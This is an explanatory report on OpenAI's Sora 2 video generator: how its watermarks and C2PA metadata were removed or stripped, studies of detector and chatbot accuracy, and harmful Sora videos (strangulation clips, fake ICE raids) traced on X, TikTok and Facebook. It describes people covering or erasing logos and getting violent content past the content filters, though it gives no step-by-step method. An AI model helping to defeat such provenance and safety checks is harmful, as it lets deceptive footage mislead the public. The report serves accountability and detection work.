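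Rubinson and Chomnalez tried one free tool, which took about four minutes and left slight blurring where the logo had been. An expert might notice the blur, but somebody scrolling on a phone probably wouldn't. These samples are tiny, but they are enough to show that the watermark is easy to remove, since a person needs only one website that works.

Farid told 404 Media that the removers were "predictable" because people had quickly defeated the watermarks on earlier AI models too. He thought OpenAI was fairly good at such safeguards but expected someone else to release a model without them. Rachel Tobac, chief executive of SocialProof Security, said a watermark would not stop persistent people from using Sora videos to trick others. She had also seen tools that broke the C2PA metadata.

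Neither of them wanted OpenAI to give up on watermarks. Tobac called a watermark the "bare minimum" and said that the metadata would still work against less persistent users. She also wanted social media companies to check for AI-generated videos when users upload them, so that identifying the videos didn't depend on the watermark alone.

In a later test, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, showed 20 fake Sora news videos to three chatbots, with and without the watermark, and asked whether each video was real and whether it was AI-generated. With the watermark removed, xAI's Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated in 95 per cent of tests, ChatGPT in 92.5 per cent and Google's Gemini in 78 per cent. With the watermark in place, the failure rates fell to 30 per cent, 7.5 per cent and zero. Chatbots are a poor substitute for a proper detector, and OpenAI acknowledged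 that ChatGPT couldn't determine whether content was AI-generated. But many people ask chatbots whether a video is real, and the watermark made a correct answer much more likely.

Detectors built to identify AI-generated video also relied partly on the watermark. In *RobustSora*, Wang, Liu and Sun (2025) assembled 3,000 real videos and 3,500 AI-generated ones, including 1,070 from Sora 2. They trained or adapted ten detection models, then tested them on AI-generated videos after erasing the watermark. The share of fakes recognised fell for every model, by between 3.7 and 9.4 percentage points. The model with the best overall accuracy caught 78 per cent of the AI-generated videos with their watermarks and 69 per cent without them.

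Erasing a logo means filling in the picture behind it, and the detectors might have been reacting to that repair. Wang and colleagues tested this by repairing a patch of the same size elsewhere in the frame and leaving the watermark alone. Accuracy fell by no more than 2 points, so most of the original drop came from the missing watermark. The effect was largest for Sora 2, at 11 to 14 points in the four detectors whose results they broke down by generator, compared with roughly 3 to 6 points for Pika and Open-Sora 2. The researchers attribute this to Sora's unusually prominent logo.

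The researchers also pasted a fake Sora watermark onto real footage. Eight of the ten models became significantly worse at recognising the footage as real, by 6 to 9 points. Somebody could use such a watermark to discredit a genuine video of police violence, for example. The training may have exaggerated the problem, because it included AI-generated videos only with their watermarks intact. When the researchers added altered examples to the training of two models, both models recovered 3 to 4 points.

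### The metadata

C2PA metadata could still help identify a Sora video that had lost its logo, and OpenAI's launch statement promised that "All Sora videos also embed C2PA metadata". A user of the forum LessWrong tested this and reported the results in *OpenAI Does Not Appear to be Applying Watermarks Honestly*. The official checking tools found no metadata in videos downloaded with the visible watermark. They found it only in a video without the watermark, which subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could download. If this was generally true, most users' downloads lacked the promised metadata.

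This was one person's test, and others got different results. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters generated a Sora clip and confirmed that it contained the metadata, which named OpenAI as the issuer. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick check in January 2026 that may explain the conflict. Whether a video had the metadata depended on how the user saved it from Sora's website. OpenAI could also have changed something between the tests. Either way, "all" was too strong, because people could get at least some videos from Sora without the metadata.

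The Washington Post then uploaded its clip to eight social media platforms. All eight stripped the metadata. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to open. So even if OpenAI had kept its promise for every file, that would have done little to help people who saw Sora videos on these platforms.

At launch, OpenAI said that "all" outputs carried a visible watermark, but by March 2026 it said only that "many" did, probably because there were known exceptions. The Washington Post had reported in October 2025 that Pro subscribers could download some videos without the logo, and that the version for software developers added neither the logo nor the metadata. In December, a spokesperson told WBUR (2025) that Sora included watermarks and C2PA metadata "on downloaded videos". In March, OpenAI promised that videos made from photos of real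 people would always have a watermark when shared, but it also repeated, word for word, its claim that all Sora videos carry metadata.

In May 2026, about three weeks after the Sora app closed, OpenAI started putting invisible watermarks in images made with its tools. It used SynthID, a Google DeepMind technology that hides a signal in the picture. Unlike metadata, the signal can survive a screenshot. OpenAI acknowledges in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that metadata "can be stripped, lost through uploads and downloads", much as Tobac had warned. The company also released a preview of a public tool that checks images for both the watermark and the metadata. It had never offered such a tool for Sora videos.

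OpenAI added SynthID to audio in July and announced in October that it was extending its watermarking to text in the European Union. Its help page on these marks lists images and audio but not video, although developers could still generate Sora 2 videos through the API until September. On the same page, OpenAI warns that a file may have come from its tools even if the checker finds nothing.

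## Harmful videos traced on other platforms

In November 2025, 404 Media published two investigations into Sora videos on other companies' platforms. The reporters started from posts on X, TikTok and Facebook and had to work out which generator had made the videos, so the link to Sora was less certain than in tests where reporters typed the prompts themselves. Unlike the test videos, these came from ordinary users and had real audiences.

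### Strangulation videos on X and TikTok

404 Media found accounts on both platforms that specialised in AI-generated videos of women and girls being strangled. The clips mostly showed a teenage girl crying and struggling until she collapsed, and one X account had posted dozens of them since mid-October. 404 Media published the report on Friday 7 November, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *OpenAI accused of ‘consistent and dangerous pattern’ rushing product to market* (2025), an Associated Press story.

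404 Media said the videos violated OpenAI's policies against violent content. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in the version effective 29 October, banned using its services for "sexual violence" and for "terrorism or violence", though this wording applies more clearly to what people do than to what they depict. *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) fits better, because it lists "graphic violence or content promoting violence" among the things OpenAI may remove from the feed. These accounts were dedicated to strangling, whereas a crime drama can include a strangling without promoting violence.

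This was a filter failure, because the violence was visible in the frames and OpenAI's filters needed no information about who would post the video or why. In OpenAI's tests, the filters had missed about 5 per cent of unsafe videos in the violence category. If each attempt independently had that chance of getting through, a user would need more than 700 attempts to collect three dozen clips. It seems more likely that someone had found wording that worked repeatedly, or that the account gathered clips from several people. Strangling may also have been harder for the filters to recognise because it leaves little blood.

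The clips were usually 10 seconds long, the length Sora produced at launch. This is consistent with 404 Media's attribution to Sora 2, but it would be weak evidence on its own because anyone can trim a video to 10 seconds.

Four days after the report, the consumer group Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2. J.B. Branch, who wrote the group's letter, told Ortutay and O'Brien that OpenAI blocked nudity but that fetish content aimed at women still got through. Ortutay and O'Brien cited the strangulation videos as an example but did not report whether X or TikTok had removed the accounts. OpenAI did not immediately respond to their request for comment on the letter.

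Branch also complained that OpenAI responded only to "the outrage of a very small population", meaning celebrities and their families. The strangulation videos partly support that complaint, because the girls in them were presumably fictional and had no estate or union to negotiate for them, as Martin Luther King Jr. and Bryan Cranston did.

### Fake immigration raids on Facebook

The other investigation began with a tip from Chad Loder, an independent researcher, about a Facebook account that posted fake raids by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In one video, an officer leads a man in a Walmart vest towards a bus. The officer's patch reads "POICE", and another man's legs pass through each other as he walks. When 404 Media published the story on 12 November, the video had 4 million views, 16,600 likes and 1,900 comments.

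The account posted several such videos a day. 404 Media reported that most had at least hundreds of thousands of views by Facebook's count, and some had more than 10 million. A fake raid on a Pizza Hut, posted on 9 November, reached 40 million views, according to MEAWW's *Fact Check* (2025).

Some viewers of the Walmart video noticed the errors. "AI the guys foot goes through his leg", one wrote. Others responded as if the arrests had happened, including one who asked whether Walmart didn't "do paperwork" before hiring people. These comments show that the video fooled some people, but not what share of the audience, because fewer than one view in 2,000 led to a comment and the reporter picked out only a few. Another video showed officers separating a mother from her baby, and some commenters wanted ICE to take the baby too. Those comments are evidence of hostility to immigrants, but people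 could have written them without believing the video.

Koebler thought the account's owner had no real interest in immigration and posted videos of raids because Facebook's algorithm promoted them and Facebook paid for them directly. By this reasoning, Facebook shows people posts they are likely to react to. Arrests provoke reactions, so the videos reach more people and the owner makes more of them.

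The account's history supports this explanation. Earlier in 2025, it had posted stolen police footage and AI-generated videos of muscular men carrying whales. A linked YouTube account had offered tips on earning money from food delivery. The mix of subjects looks more like someone trying out topics until one became popular than a political campaign. The view counts show that the raid videos found an audience, but only Meta, Facebook's owner, could confirm how its system ranked them or what it paid this account.

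Meta did not immediately respond when 404 Media asked whether the account broke its rules. On 11 November, two days after posting the Pizza Hut video, the owner had added a disclaimer describing it as AI-generated entertainment. By March 2026 the raid videos that 404 Media had reported on were gone, according to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien's *Flood of AI-generated ICE videos risks undermining trust in real footage*, a Euronews report. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien did not specify whether Meta or the owner had removed them.

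### Whether the raid videos came from Sora

None of the raid videos had a visible AI watermark. 404 Media gave three grounds for attributing them to Sora:

- All of them had text over the three areas of the picture where Sora placed its watermark.
- Their style resembled that of Sora videos.
- 404 Media had used Sora to make very similar videos.

The text is the strongest of the three pieces of evidence. A caption might cover one of those areas by chance, but captions over all three areas in every video suggest that somebody was hiding a logo. Covering a logo with text also takes less effort than using a watermark removal site. Style is weaker evidence, since other generators could make realistic clips with speech. 404 Media's test showed that Sora could have made the videos, but a rival such as Google's Veo 3 might have been able to make them too.

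The article's fourth clue is the timing of a change in the account's videos. The account had posted crude AI-generated deportation videos since February, with arms that came off and people who vanished. Their type and style changed dramatically on 1 October, the day after Sora 2's release, and around then the account started using recognisable shops and restaurants, which were common in Sora videos. However, Sora was then open by invitation only, in the United States and Canada, and 404 Media thought the owner might live in Cyprus. The owner could have bought an invitation online, but would have had to act quickly.

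Together, the clues make Sora the most likely source, though they don't justify 404 Media's "obviously". Malashenko (2025), in *Fact Check*, for the fact-checking website Lead Stories, was more cautious about a similar video, a fake Walmart raid that appeared on TikTok on 22 October. It had the same flags and the word "Deportation", and a third banner with the number 897, which was also in the Facebook account's name. It was probably a copy of one of that account's videos. Malashenko concluded that the video was AI-generated, citing an officer with no head and police tape that ran through another officer's body. She did not name a generator, and errors like these would rarely identify one.

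OpenAI could have checked the videos with its internal tracing tools. The Business & Human Rights Centre (earlier called BHRRC) asked the company about the allegations on 4 December and published part of its reply in *OpenAI responds to concerns about Sora's alleged generation of dehumanising ICE raid videos* (2025). OpenAI wrote that deceptive content "requires an ecosystem-wide effort" and listed its watermarks, metadata and tracing systems. OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied in the quoted part that Sora had made the raid videos.

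Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights group WITNESS, criticised OpenAI for not giving frontline journalists practical detection tools. The Centre quoted him in *Generative AI companies face allegations of prioritising profits over effective rightsholder-oriented guardrails*. His criticism applies here because 404 Media had to infer from captions and dates what a public version of OpenAI's tracing tools might have shown in minutes.

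### Deception that a filter cannot see

A filter could have blocked the strangulation videos based on what they showed. The raid videos were the kind of deception that OpenAI had admitted its classifiers could not easily detect, because an invented officer arresting an invented man could also appear in a drama or satire.

OpenAI's guidance from before Sora 2's release, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), banned misleading content and any attempt to "obscure or hide the use of AI technology". But users could cover the logo after downloading a video, when Sora's filters had already run.

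Sometimes the person who posted a video as real hadn't made it. In January 2026, *Fact Check* (Thompson, 2026), also from Lead Stories, traced a clip of a woman fighting off an ICE agent outside a market. An Instagram account had posted it without a caption on 3 January, among several near-identical versions. On 19 January, an X user presented it as showing a brave woman resisting arrest. The same day, an Instagram user added a quotation in which she called herself a Cherokee, although she never says this in the video. A check when the video was made couldn't have caught the quotation, because someone else invented it 16 days after the video first appeared.

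### Later fakes and how people traced them

The fact-checks from December and January include stronger evidence of Sora's involvement than 404 Media had. Duke's *Fact Check* for Lead Stories examined a video of New York police confronting ICE agents, posted on Instagram on 6 December. Duke found that its first scene had appeared two days earlier on another creator's Instagram account. That creator had at least two Sora accounts, one of which hosted similar videos, and several of the creator's TikTok videos carried the Sora logo. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact used the same method for TikTok videos of a fictional retirement village. The creator had removed the watermark for TikTok, but PolitiFact found the same videos under the same username in the Sora app.

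Other videos were easy to trace because nobody had removed the logo. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2025) reported that it was visible in a video of a fake deportation flight from Minnesota, which an X user had shared as real. Tereszcuk's *Fact Check* identified a video of a fake ICE visit to a California university classroom in the same way, and a search found no news reports of the visit. A logo is good evidence but not proof, since people can add a fake one, as Wang and colleagues did in their experiment.

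A visible logo did not always prevent deception either. In February 2026, the German public broadcaster ZDF showed a clip of ICE agents separating a mother from her children on its evening news, with the Sora watermark visible. heise online's *ZDF recalls correspondent after AI fiasco* reported that ZDF apologised and recalled its correspondent. If professional journalists could miss the logo or fail to act on it, people scrolling through Facebook probably did too.

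Platforms sometimes added their own labels. DW's *Fact check* (2026) describes a fake video of ICE agents at a school soccer match that TikTok had marked as AI-generated. DW identified other fakes from gibberish on subway signs and uniforms, but the gibberish did not show that the videos came from Sora.

The weakest attribution came in March 2026. TruthScan, a company that sells AI detection, collected more than 200 fake ICE videos from one Instagram account and shared its data with Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien. Most of the videos had no watermark. TruthScan attributed them all to Sora 2 because each lasted exactly 10 or 15 seconds, the two lengths Sora offered. That pattern is stronger evidence across 200 videos than in one, but a creator could cut clips from any generator to those lengths. Creators also used more than one tool. PolitiFact found that the maker of a fake video of a priest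 turning away ICE agents sold courses on earning money with generators such as Sora 2 and Veo.

Euronews credited its pictures to the same account that Duke had earlier linked to Sora profiles and logos. So Sora probably did make many of the 200 videos, but Duke's search is better evidence of this than the videos' length.

Software could not replace this kind of search. *Retrieval-Driven Training-Free AI-Generated Video Attribution* (2026) presents a method for identifying a video's generator from traces across its frames. The method's best match was correct only 20.5 per cent of the time, which the researchers reported was better than existing methods.

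### Why the cases give no rate

One authentic example shows that a safeguard failed, and dozens on a single account show that it failed repeatedly. Estimating how often Sora produced harmful videos would also require the total number of videos people made or attempted, which OpenAI had but the reporters did not. The reporters followed tips and looked for harmful content, while fact-checkers chose videos that were already spreading, so neither group had a representative sample. Their counts could also be too low, because some Sora videos circulated without a logo, or too high, because reporters may have attributed videos from other generators to Sora.

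View counts do not solve this problem. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* counts a view whenever a post appears in someone's feed. If Facebook counted the Walmart video similarly, many of its 4 million views came from people who scrolled past it. The same report found that the most widely viewed posts in early 2026 made up only a small fraction of US views, so even a very popular video is weak evidence of what most people saw.

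Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute told DW that the fake videos made it very difficult to tell what was real. This mattered in Minneapolis, where genuine eyewitness videos had contradicted official accounts of two fatal shootings by federal agents. Koebler argued that videos of fake raids would also numb people to real ones. Both concerns are plausible, but none of these investigations measured whether viewers had come to doubt real footage or care less about it.

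Videos of fake raids continued to spread after OpenAI closed the Sora app in April 2026. In October, URL Media's *Is It Real?* (2026) reported that fake encounters with ICE agents were still going viral every day without warnings from the platforms. Some may have been old Sora clips, or newer ones that developers made through the API before it closed in September. Creators could also use other generators. On 2 December, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) debunked an AI-generated video of a judge being arrested at a farmers' market in Virginia.
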